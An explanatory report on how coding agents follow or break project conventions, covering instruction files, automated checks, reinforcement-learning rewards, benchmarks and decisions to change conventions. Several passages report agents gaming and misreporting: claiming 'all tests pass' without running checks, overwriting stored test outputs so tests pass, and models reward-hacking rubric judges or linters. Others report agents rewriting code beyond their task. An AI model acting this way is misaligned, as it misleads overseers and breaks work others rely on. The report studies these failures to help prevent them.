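Suppose that after the failed import, someone on the billing team adds "use proper dates" to AGENTS.md. An agent could easily take this as a reason to switch to year-first dates again. A more useful instruction would be:

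> In every file that `exports/` writes, format dates as DD/MM/YYYY (`03/04/2026` for 3 April 2026), because the accounting team's nightly import stops on any other format. The exception is `exports/audit.py`, which writes YYYY-MM-DD. After changing an export, run `pytest tests/test_export_dates.py`.

| Part | What it says | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Use DD/MM/YYYY | The agent choosing the format it considers best |
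| Scope | Files that `exports/` writes | The agent changing dates in the database or on the website |
| Exception | `audit.py` writes YYYY-MM-DD | The agent "correcting" a file that is meant to differ |
| Example | 3 April 2026 is `03/04/2026` | The agent leaving out zeros or swapping the day and month |
| Reason | The accounting import stops on other formats | The agent treating the format as a matter of taste |
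| Check | Run the date tests | The agent finishing without noticing a mistake |

The date in the example should have a single-digit day and a different single-digit month. An example for 4 April wouldn't show whether the day or the month comes first, and one for 25 December wouldn't show that single digits need a leading zero. The example should also give the date in words, since `03/04/2026` alone is ambiguous. The test should compare the exported text with `03/04/2026` instead of reading the date back, because reading it back could hide a mistake, just as a round-trip unit conversion can.

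Voria and colleagues recommend that each rule state one concrete behaviour as a command, without qualifiers such as "when appropriate", which leave the decision to the model. They also advise favouring rules that leave evidence in the files when followed.

Naming the test command should make agents more likely to run it, judging by how they responded to the mention of `uv`, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Yang et al., 2026) tested contribution rules and found that some agents wrote "all tests pass" without having run a matching check. Having a server run the test on every proposed change is more dependable.

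The new instruction is much longer than the original, so the team should write this much detail only for rules that an agent can't infer and that matter if broken. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise advise leaving out anything the README already covers. If a formatter sets the indentation automatically, the file only needs to name the formatter.

### Should a rule state its reason?

No published experiment appears to have tested coding agents on the same rules with and without the reasons for them, so the case for mentioning the accounting import rests on argument and on evidence from other settings.

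A reason can help an agent in situations that the rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose someone asks the agent for a program outside the `exports` folder that resends failed invoices to accounting. The rule doesn't cover that program, but an agent that knows the reason can tell that it needs day-first dates too. Or suppose a bank asks for its own file, with the year first. An agent that knows only the rule would put that file in `exports` and use day-first dates. If it also knows the reason, it can see that the rule was meant for accounting and ask whether the bank's file should be another exception. A reason also helps the maintainers, who can reconsider the rule if the accounting team replaces its import.

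However, stating the reason for a convention can make an agent less likely to follow it. If the only reason is that others follow the convention, an agent that judges rules on their merits may discount it. The stated reason may also be incomplete. If the accounting import starts to accept both formats, that reason no longer applies, and the agent might switch formats even though a customer's script still depends on the old one.

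The closest experiment involved purchasing rather than code. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a printer toner supplier. A state regulation required a certified supplier for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

When the prompt only stated the requirement, ten of the 12 models always complied. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the 12, including from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. The fine only equalled the saving, and the company probably wouldn't have to pay it, so breaking the rule looked worthwhile. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which daycare centres introduced a fine for late pickups and more parents came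 late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

These results show that information added to a rule can weaken it, but a small fine is very different from a broken import. The purchasing assistant also had instructions to save money, whereas a coding agent gains little by changing a date format. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rules should never include reasons.

The wording of the rule mattered too. When the prompt reported that the regulation existed instead of saying that it "requires" certified suppliers, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance fell from 100% to 60%. Instruction files should therefore state rules as commands, even if they also explain them.

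When a convention is arbitrary, the author can explain what would break if the agent ignored it, rather than defend the choice. "The accounting import stops on any other format" is harder to dismiss than "for consistency". If nothing would break, the author can say so: "Tabs and spaces would both work, but this project uses tabs. Don't convert existing files." This may stop an agent from looking for a better option, though nobody seems to have tested this.

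A fairly simple test of whether reasons help could give agents each rule alone, with its reason, or with an irrelevant sentence of the same length to control for the extra text. Some tasks should fall clearly under the rule, and others should be cases its author hadn't considered. Researchers would also need to report arbitrary rules separately from rules with a purpose of their own, since reasons might help with one kind and harm the other.

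### Stale, contradictory and overlong files

Agents can follow an instruction file even when it is outdated. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Xu and Wu tested this with Claude Code and Codex, which followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. When the researchers added a one-sentence fix, the share of choices that followed the code instead of the file rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

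A general instruction to trust the code over the instruction file can cause problems during a planned change, when the file may describe the new convention while most of the code still uses the old one. An agent following that instruction would keep writing code that later has to be converted. It should check which convention is newer and report the conflict.

Teams can help keep instruction files current by treating them as part of the code. A pull request that changes the export format should also update the rule about it. This takes some discipline, since developers rarely delete anything from these files. A rule that names a file or command is easier to keep current, because a script can check that the file or command still exists. A vague rule such as "Use proper dates" could be out of date for years without anyone noticing.

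Instruction files in the same repository can contradict each other. A team that uses two agents might keep both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, then change a date-format rule in only one. It is safer to keep the rules in one file and have the other point to it, if the tool supports that. Nested files need the same care, because tools differ in how they combine them.

Little evidence exists on how long an instruction file should be. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites advice to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, but notes that no controlled comparison has validated it. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear link between a file's length and the share of tasks solved. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance.

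Length matters if the tool cuts the instruction file off. Codex stops reading instructions at a size limit, so a rule at the end of a very long file may never reach the model. Users can raise the limit, and OpenAI suggests splitting large files across nested folders.

The length of the session may matter more than the length of the instruction file. McMillan found that agents followed instructions less well as a session went on. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) also describes compliance falling as the agent wrote more functions. For a long task, the user could split the work into several sessions or ask the agent to reread the relevant rules before it commits. On the billing program, the agent would check the date rule again after changing the last export, because it may have written hundreds of lines since it first read the file.

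## Checking conventions automatically and training on the results

An agent may forget a rule late in a long session and still comply with it if a server checks the finished change. Developers can use several kinds of automatic check, and each detects different mistakes.

### From formatter to staged release

If an agent edits the program that writes the shop's order feed, the change could go through seven checks before it reaches every consumer.

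A formatter, such as Black for Python, parses code and rewrites it in a fixed layout. On a server, it usually runs in a mode that fails if the layout is wrong, without changing the file. It enforces indentation and spacing but doesn't check what the names and values mean.

Next, a linter searches the code for listed patterns, such as an unused import, a function name in the wrong style or a handler that catches every error. Teams can add their own patterns. A linter can require function names to start with `get_`, but it can't check whether those functions get the right data.

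A type checker traces values through a program and reports any whose type doesn't fit where they're used. If the agent renames an order's `total` field but misses a line that reads the old name, the type checker can find that line. However, it doesn't check code in other repositories that uses the field, and it can't distinguish days from hours if both are plain whole numbers.

Snapshot tests run a program on fixed input and compare the output with a saved copy. They can catch differences that nobody thought to write a rule about, but only in output that the input produces. For example, if the input has no cancelled orders, the test won't detect a change in how the program spells "cancelled". A failure can also come from an intended change rather than a mistake, so these tools usually have a command that replaces the saved copy with the new output.

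The schema-compatibility gate, the registry check described earlier, blocks a new schema if old and new programs couldn't read each other's data. It catches removed fields and changed types but misses a new value in a field that the schema describes only as text.

In consumer-driven contract testing, each consumer's team writes its expectations as tests, and the producer runs them all before a release. For example, a refund team could require a cancelled order to have the exact status "cancelled". These tests can check meaning as well as form, but they cover only the expectations that consumers have written as tests, which would leave out those of a customer's accountant who uses a private script.

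The last check is a staged release, in which the new version handles a small share of orders while the team compares its errors and business figures with the old version's. This can reveal a dependence that nobody knew about, but it exposes some real customers to the fault. It also needs enough data. If customers normally cancel 5% of orders, the chance that 40 orders include no cancellations is 0.95⁴⁰, about 13%, so a lack of refunds could be luck. The team would need 90 orders to bring that chance below 1%.

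### Five changes, seven checks

Suppose the agent makes five separate changes to the feed's program:

- It reindents the source file.
- It renames the field `total` to `order_total`.
- It respells the status "cancelled" as "canceled".
- It gives delivery times in hours instead of days, so 3 becomes 72.
- It lists the oldest order first instead of the newest.

Each time, it updates the rest of its own repository to match. The schema describes the status as text and the delivery time as a whole number. The stored output covers several orders, including a cancelled one.

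| Change | Formatter | Linter | Type checker | Stored output | Schema gate | Contract test | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted file | Caught | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Renamed field | – | – | – | Caught | Caught | If written | Caught |
| Respelled status | – | – | – | Caught | – | If written | Caught |
| Changed unit | – | – | – | Caught | – | If written | Perhaps |
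| Reordered list | – | – | – | Caught | – | If written | Perhaps |

"If written" means a consumer must have a test for that detail. A staged release catches the new spelling because the warehouse program stops with an error. The new unit and order raise no error, so the team would notice them only if it tracked a figure they affect.

Comparing the feed with the stored output catches all four changes, but a failed comparison shows only that the output is different. An agent that thinks hours are clearer than days may see the failure as expected and replace the stored output with the new one. The tests then pass, and the website shows customers a delivery time of 72 days. A contract test that checks that a three-day delivery appears as 3 would still fail, and it would show whose program depends on the old unit.

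The same gap appeared in Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor who wanted the library to leave out certain extra fields when it writes data. The contributor's first version changed a public schema, and a reviewer objected that this would break existing users' code, so the contributor added a new parameter instead. Both versions could pass a test of the feature alone, but the first would fail a test that uses the schema as older code does.

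### Checkers, prose and error messages

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. For example, a formatter should handle indentation so that neither a reviewer nor a language model has to. Rules that need judgement, such as "explain any unusual rounding in a comment", are better written as prose, because a program can detect a comment but can't easily tell whether it explains anything. The rule about invoice dates belongs in both the instruction file, which helps the agent get the format right at the start, and the test, which catches the mistake if it doesn't.

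Jarmak also distinguishes a review that only records an objection from one that can stop the change. If a server reports a failed contract test but still allows the release, the agent can finish its task without dealing with the failure.

A good error message can teach the agent the convention when it needs it. Suppose the date test fails with this message:

> Expected '03/04/2026', got '2026-04-03'

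The agent could easily decide that the expected value is out of date. A more useful message would be:

> Invoice exports use DD/MM/YYYY because the accounting import stops on any other format. 3 April 2026 should appear as 03/04/2026. Correct the code in `exports/`.

In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests of tool calls, giving the model a list of specific errors helped far more than asking it to try again, which supports this approach. Those errors concerned the structure of a call, however, so a benefit for coding conventions is likely but not certain. The agent shouldn't be allowed to change the checks used to judge its work, including stored outputs and consumers' contracts.

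### Why training on tests leaves conventions out

Developers also use automatic checks to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses a typical score for bug fixes. The scorer applies the model's patch to a fresh copy of the repository, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The patch scores 1 if the tests for the bug pass and the other tests still pass, and 0 otherwise.

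Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the billing program's rounding fix. Six pass the tests, but three of those also change the date format. In one common method, the push towards or away from each attempt depends on its advantage, which is its score minus the average for the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The average score is 6/8, or 0.75, so every passing attempt has an advantage of 0.25, whether it kept the date format or changed it. Training therefore reinforces both behaviors equally.

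Now suppose the scorer adds 0.5 to any passing attempt that keeps the date format. The average score rises to about 0.94. Training then favors keeping the format, because attempts that pass and keep it have an advantage of 0.56, compared with 0.06 for those that pass but change it and −0.94 for those that fail.

Training on tests can still affect whether an agent follows an untested convention if following it makes the tests more likely to pass, but nothing guarantees that following it will have that effect. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that rewards for turning written requirements into code share a focus on functional correctness.

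In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) similarly writes about training its own models that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent", because what maintainers want may depend on offline discussions or project conventions that the task doesn't mention. Some tasks also had tests that required a typo in the output, so a model that spelled the word correctly would have failed. The team used a language model to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

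### Three benchmarks for what tests miss

Training agents to follow conventions requires a way to score how well they follow them. The rules in SWE-Gate come from code review, as do those in SWE-Shield, the benchmark in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*. SWE-NFI (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve code without changing its behaviour.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the rules | Judge |
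|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gate | 303 from 75 repositories | Review comments | Executable tests |
| SWE-Shield | 495 from 6 repositories | Review discussions | Vote of three language models |
| SWE-NFI | 188 from 48 repositories | Research papers, GitHub issues and Python guides | Code analysers and scripts |

SWE-Gate used language models to extract requirements from review comments, transfer them to suitable code in other repositories, and plant a bug in that code. Each task has one test for the bug and another for the requirement. It also has two reference repairs, one that passes both tests and one that passes only the bug test. In one task, the program has to raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the added requirement is that the error message name the type. Researchers checked every task by hand.

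Four models attempted each task once without seeing the requirement and once with it.

| Model | Fixed the bug | Met the requirement, among fixes | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

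Even when the models were given the requirement, 221 of their 644 working fixes broke it. The last column best shows how much stating a requirement helps, because the middle column compares different sets of fixes. With one attempt per condition, the smaller differences could be chance.

The three stronger models did worst on requirements to apply a fix beyond the reported case, which 46 to 63% of their working fixes met. They did better on requirements to keep a missing value distinct from an empty one, which 74 to 82% of their working fixes met. SWE-Gate excludes requests about formatting and naming, so it provides little evidence about the most arbitrary conventions.

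SWE-Shield keeps the original issues and links them to 1,787 rules from past reviews. One Django rule is that a file-locking function should catch only the error for a blocked operation. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error instead, which would change behaviour that existing code relies on.

Agents passed the tests on 70 to 77% of the issues from SWE-bench Verified, but only 33 to 43% of their patches followed every rule that applied. Excluding patches to which no rule applied, full compliance was 43 to 54%. The benchmark's "pass but violate" figures also include those patches, so they overstate the number of broken rules.

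Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules. The association was at most 0.12 for every agent, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Errors by the judge may partly explain this, because it disagreed with human experts on about a fifth of a sample, and random errors would make a real link look weaker. When agents received the rules and revised their patches, fewer patches had violations (30.80%, down from 37.15%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but most models then passed slightly fewer tests.

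SWE-NFI uses 92 general rules for Python, such as adding documentation to functions and limiting how deeply code is nested. It scores agents on how much they increase the share of these rules that the code follows. An agent's work receives a score only if it passes checks that the important behaviour is unchanged, and at most 70.0% of valid outputs passed. When three models used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, only 5 to 12% of their valid outputs passed. The same models achieved 59 to 67% in another scaffold, so mini-SWE-agent probably caused many of the failures.

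Agents sometimes improved the code more than the human developers had, but not on the 14 rules about program logic. On those, the best agent gained an average of 1.3 percentage points and the humans 1.5. Each rule is worth 7.1 points, so the difference amounts to about one rule in every 36 tasks. SWE-NFI uses the same rules for every project, so an agent could score well while ignoring the conventions of the repository it is editing.

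### What happens when models train on style scores

A linter can supply a training reward directly. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, including one from Pylint, a Python linter. The Pylint reward reflects problems such as undefined names, unused imports and poor style, and applies only to code that parses.

Such training can improve the score without making the code better. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code. In some, models satisfied an analyser with fixes that reviewers didn't accept. In others, models trained by reinforcement learning produced trivial code. A function that does almost nothing triggers few linter warnings, so a style score needs a functional test alongside it.

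Kadam also compared ten techniques with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several versions and a program picks one, partly by its analyser results. With the same number of model calls, training beat best-of-n only on the issue counts that the analysers produced. In a wider test on one model, only one of 66 techniques clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, which is about what would be expected by chance. A team could therefore try generating several patches and choosing the one with the fewest violations before training a model. The evidence comes from one author's preprint and concerns general code quality, not projects' own conventions.

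Rubrics can cover rules that a linter can't. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model usually judges whether the output meets them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to add long self-assessments to their answers, which misled the judge. *Sphinx* (2026) trains models to review pull requests with a checklist, and reduces the reward for overlong comments, which could otherwise satisfy more checklist items just by being longer.

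Rubric scores for coding agents can predict whether a patch works. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubrics ranked a working patch above a failing one for the same task about 83% of the time on average. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 24 features of agents' behaviour and on feedback from real use. On tasks where the choice among eight attempts could matter, choosing with this model raised the success rate by 15.9 percentage points over choosing at random. Both studies measured success by functional tests, so neither shows that training on these scores would teach a model to follow conventions.

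### One project's habit can be another's mistake

No published study appears to have trained a model on the conventions of some projects and then measured its compliance in others. Such a model would probably make mistakes where the projects' conventions conflict. For example, a model that learned from Django to put an issue number in every commit message would break Flask's conflicting rule if it did the same there.

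Mixing projects in the training data doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose 70% of the training tasks come from projects that require the number, 30% come from projects that forbid it, and the model can't tell which kind of project it is working in. It is right 70% of the time if it always includes the number, but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if it includes the number in 70% of its messages. Training therefore favours always including it, which breaks the rule in every project that forbids it.

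If each task included its project's rule, the model could get every task right, but only by reading the rule. Training could include pairs of similar tasks with opposite rules, so that no fixed habit would work for both. Researchers could then test the model on new projects, including some with rules that are rare in its training data.

Another approach is to store a project's conventions outside the model. *Learning to Commit* (2026) builds a memory from a repository's past changes, and the agent consults it before writing a new pull request. A team can give the agent a different memory for each repository, so it need not apply Django's conventions when working on Flask. The researchers have tested the method on only one internal repository. A memory built from old changes could also preserve a convention that the team has since dropped.

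## Deciding when to change a convention

Teams can have good reasons to drop a convention, and an agent that never questioned the rules would keep following some that no longer help anyone. But an agent can also convince itself to drop a rule that people need.

### The argument from arbitrariness

Suppose the billing program numbers its invoices INV-1043, INV-1044 and so on. A coding agent redesigning the invoice page sees the prefix as clutter and reasons as follows:

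1. The prefix is arbitrary, because "B-" would have worked just as well.
2. Arbitrary rules have no purpose.
3. Breaking a rule that has no purpose costs nothing.
4. So dropping the prefix costs nothing.

The INV prefix is arbitrary, but there is still a reason to keep it. The team may have had no reason to choose INV over B, and almost any prefix would have worked as long as everyone used the same one. But customers now type the invoice number into their bank transfers, and the accounting program finds those payments by searching for "INV-". If the agent drops the prefix, the program will stop matching new payments to invoices.

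The third step is doubtful too. Breaking a rule that began with no purpose can still cause serious problems, because people may have come to rely on it, as Hyrum's law predicts.

The argument nearly works when nobody else is involved. If a developer names her temporary variables after birds, and no other person or program uses those names, an agent loses almost nothing by calling a new variable `total`.

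### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton describes a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer won't let him until he can explain what the fence is for. For an agent, this means finding out why a rule exists before removing it.

People often pass on a rule without its reason. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments in which participants learned that an action was inadvisable, such as eating poisonous berries, and taught this to the next group, which taught another. The teachers increasingly gave bare commands instead of information. By the fourth generation, participants reliably concluded that the action was forbidden and would be punished. A code comment that says only "never change this" could likewise have started as practical advice.

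Some old rules no longer have any users. Suppose the billing program pads each customer's name to 30 characters because of a printer that the company scrapped years ago. If nobody remembers the printer, a strict reading of Chesterton would keep the padding forever. But knowing about the printer wouldn't show that the padding is safe to remove, because someone may since have written an import that starts reading the amount at character 31. The agent therefore needs to know who relies on the padding now, and the original reason is useful mainly as a clue to that.

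### Can a pointless rule be useful?

In one simulation, a rule with no direct benefit helped a group learn to enforce a beneficial one. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks by trial and error to collect berries for points. One kind of berry was poisonous. Eating it cut the value of later berries from four points to one, but only after 100 time steps, so it was hard for a network to learn which berry had caused the loss.

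In some runs, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the other agents, and any of them could then punish it with a beam. The offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. Other runs had a second taboo, on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned faster with both taboos than with one. The groups with both taboos also earned significantly more in the fourth and fifth tenths of training. The extra taboo created more offenders early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing, and more reliable punishment then taught them to avoid the poison. When Köster and colleagues put single agents in a room with one marked offender, those trained with both taboos punished it sooner.

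Little of this carries over to software. The simulated agents had to learn how to enforce a rule, whereas a linter does not. The researchers also chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. Avoiding the harmless berry only spared agents punishment, while using the INV prefix gets payments matched. Practising on trivial faults might conceivably make human reviewers better at spotting serious ones, but it might also use up their attention. The experiment gives the billing team no reason to keep padding names for a printer it no longer has.

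### Five questions before a change

An agent that is thinking of changing a convention can ask:

1. Would another choice have served? If not, as with escaping user input, the rule has a purpose of its own and the agent should comply whatever others do.
2. Who relies on the current choice?
3. Can they all move together?
4. Does the agent have the authority to make the change?
5. Can someone undo it?

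If another choice would have served, the remaining answers determine whether to comply, ask, propose or act.

| What the agent finds | What it should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Others rely on the convention, and the task doesn't require a change | Comply | Keep the INV prefix while redesigning the invoice page |
| The request is unclear, or the agent can't tell who relies on the convention | Ask | Check whether "use ISO dates everywhere" includes the accounting export |
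| A change looks worthwhile, but the consumers can't move together or someone else must decide | Propose | Suggest year-first dates to the billing and accounting teams |
| The agent knows every consumer, can update them all at once, has authority, and someone can undo the change | Act | Rename a private function and its three callers during a refactoring |

An agent may be able to edit more than its user has the authority to change. For example, an agent working for a billing developer may have access to both the billing and accounting repositories, but the developer can't approve a change on the accounting team's behalf.

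A change can also be harder to undo than it looks. Restoring the old code in Git doesn't recall 400 invoices that customers have already received. If a change would be hard to undo, the agent should get explicit approval, even when all the other considerations support the change. While it waits for a reply to a question or proposal, it should keep following the existing convention.

### What a change costs

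A better format can still be a poor investment. Suppose 12 programs read the invoice dates, each would take six hours to update, and running both formats during the changeover would take another 20 hours. The total is

12 × 6 + 20 = 92 hours

If year-first dates would save two hours a month, the company needs 92/2 = 46 months, or nearly four years, to recover the 92 hours spent on the change. If it plans to replace the billing program in three years, it will save only 72 hours, for a net loss of 20.

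Coding agents could speed up the updates. If each one took an hour, including review, the total would fall to 32 hours, and the change would save that much time in 16 months. Running both formats would account for 20 of the 32 hours, and faster coding might not reduce that much, because both formats have to run until the slowest team has switched.

The work and the savings may also fall to different people. In this example, the consumers' teams do 72 of the 92 hours of work, while the billing team might get the whole saving.

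A converter may provide the benefit of a new convention without requiring others to switch. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters as one way to make products compatible, along with decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader. The billing program could use year-first dates internally and convert them to day-first in the function that writes the export. If that took four hours to build and saved the same two hours a month, it would make up the time spent in two months.

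### Why a group can stay with a worse standard

Even when a change would leave everyone better off, nobody may be willing to start. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a shared standard can't trap an industry in an inferior one if the firms have the same preferences and complete information.

Suppose three teams decide in turn whether to switch to a new format, and each knows that all of them would rather be on it together. If the first two have switched, the third will too, because staying would leave it alone on the old format. The second team can predict this, so it will switch if the first does. The first team can predict both decisions, so it switches.

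With incomplete information, a group can get stuck with an old convention, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". This can happen in the invoice game (1 if both stay, 1.2 if both switch, 0 for a mismatch) if either team can go first and the other then has a chance to follow. If billing thinks accounting will follow with probability p, going first is worth 1.2p. Waiting is worth at least 1, because billing can still follow if accounting moves. Billing should therefore go first only if p is above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

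Suppose both teams would follow if the other switched first, but each thinks there is only a 70% chance that the other would. Going first is then worth only 0.84, so both wait and keep a format they want to leave. An honest message from either team would solve the problem. Messages are less reliable when the teams want different things, because a team that prefers the old format can claim it won't follow even if it would.

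When a convention changes gradually, the first users to switch bear a disproportionate share of the temporary burden of incompatibility, so everyone has a reason to let others go first. Farrell and Saloner point this out in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). They also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which a new standard takes over and strands users of the old one. A customer whose private script reads day-first dates could be stranded this way. It helps if one body can decide for everyone, as the committee could when it renamed genes whose names Excel was altering.

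### Moving in stages

A staged migration makes it cheaper to go first, because the old and new forms work side by side. For the invoice dates, it could go like this:

1. **Add the new form.** The billing program writes a second file with year-first dates and leaves the original file alone.
2. **Support both.** A test checks that the two files contain the same invoices with the same dates.
3. **Move the consumers.** Each team switches to the new file when it is ready, and can switch back if something fails.
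4. **Measure the remaining use.** Access records show who still opens the old file. The billing team could also announce a trial and withhold the file for one morning, which may reveal readers it didn't know about.
5. **Remove the old form.** The team deletes the old export once nobody needs it, allowing for programs that run only at the end of the year.

A team that stops halfway through a format change has to maintain both formats indefinitely, which may be worse than keeping only the old one. Before adding the new format, the team should therefore set a date for removing the old one and choose someone responsible for meeting it.

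Strapi, a website content management system, offers a temporary way to keep the old response format during the move from version 4 to version 5. In version 4, an article's title is at `data.attributes.title`. Version 5 removes the `attributes` layer, so the title is at `data.title`. Without this option, a client that still looks inside `attributes` will stop with an error or show a blank title, depending on how it handles missing values.

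To get the old layout back, a client adds the header `Strapi-Response-Format: v4` to its requests. Strapi advises developers to save sample responses before using the header, so they can compare the results. They then add it to every request from old clients, update and test each consumer, and remove the header from those that are ready. If the server logs the header, developers can also see which clients still use the old format.

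Version 5 also replaces each item's `id` with a new identifier called `documentId`. Responses always contain `documentId`, but they include the old `id` only with the header. A client that has stored the old numbers could therefore work throughout the migration and then fail when someone removes the header. An agent updating such a client has to handle its stored identifiers as well as the layout.

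Strapi also made the new format the default, so a forgotten client will receive it as soon as the server moves to version 5. Keeping the old format as the default would have protected that client but given developers less reason to finish the migration.

### When the convention is unsafe

Sometimes a convention is dangerous. For example, every database query in a project might insert the user's text without escaping it. An agent writing a new query should escape the text anyway, because no other code depends on the new query being unsafe. It should also explain the change in style in the pull request and report the old queries.

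Deciding whether to change an unsafe convention is harder when other programs depend on it. Suppose a company's programs put their access keys in the URLs they request, and its servers only accept them there. Servers often log URLs, so anyone who can read the logs can copy the keys. If an agent moves the key to a header in one program, the servers will reject that program's requests, but following the convention in a new program exposes another key.

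The company can fix this in stages, starting by making the servers accept keys in either place. In the meantime, it can remove keys from the logs and restrict who reads them without changing any client.

Safety can also change whether a migration is worthwhile. If the exposed keys create a 2% chance each year of losing 10,000 hours to a break-in, the expected loss is 200 hours a year. A 92-hour migration that removed the risk would make up for the time it took in less than six months. If the logs were public, a manager might reasonably block the old method at once and accept that some programs would stop working. The agent should make sure someone with the authority to do this knows about the danger, but it shouldn't cause the outage on its own initiative.

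### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, including how much initiative to take. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added two principles for agents to its document, the Model Spec, in September 2025. One limits an agent to actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. Under the other, an agent should prefer reversible actions, disrupt as little as possible, and minimise and disclose anything irreversible. OpenAI's summaries of later updates, up to August 2026, list no change to either principle.

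OpenAI (2025) explains that a model's mistakes can do less harm if it controls side effects, expresses uncertainty and stays within bounds. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in unstated details within these limits. In the invoice case, the agent could choose how to write the rounding function, but changing the date format would be outside the agreed scope.

The Model Spec also lets a model treat some tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This would presumably cover a project's contribution guide that an agent opens during a task.

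Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons, which it believes makes training more likely to produce good values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. For example, a user who asks for one bug fix probably wants the rest of the code to work too, so Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them.

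Anthropic also asks Claude to prioritize human oversight even over ethics for now, because a model may have mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of its situation. This priority concerns people's ability to correct AI systems rather than conventions such as date formats, but the billing agent's mistake also came from limited understanding.

Both documents support leaving the invoice dates alone and mentioning any concern about them. An agent should also say so when it won't do part of a task, such as putting an access key in a web address. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to make clear where it isn't helping, though Claude needn't always give its reasons.

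Both documents describe goals, and models don't always meet them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Zhu and colleagues recorded over-editing by GPT-5.4, which came out about six months after OpenAI adopted its principle of minimal disruption.

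### Strict deference or judgement

One view is that agents should always follow existing conventions unless someone tells them otherwise. An agent working from the repository can't see agreements made elsewhere, such as a phone call in which two managers settled on a format. The same model may also repeat a mistake across thousands of projects. And asking takes little time compared with fixing a breakage. If a question takes a developer five minutes and a broken import wastes 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, asking is worthwhile if it has more than a 5/1,200 chance, or about 0.4%, of preventing the breakage.

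There are several arguments for letting an agent use judgement instead of always asking or deferring. An agent that asks about 40 small choices takes up more than three hours of a developer's time, and the developer may start approving them without reading. An agent also can't simply defer to the written rules when they contradict each other or the code. If it always deferred, it would copy the unsafe database queries into new code and keep padding names for the scrapped printer.

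An agent should use more of its own judgement when it can better tell who relies on a choice. For a private function, it can usually find every caller, run the tests and undo a mistake, so it has little reason to ask about each detail. For a file or API that other people use, it often can't see the consumers, so it should defer by default and propose any change it thinks worthwhile. Better models may trace more of those consumers, but they still can't find a script on a customer's laptop by searching the company's repositories.
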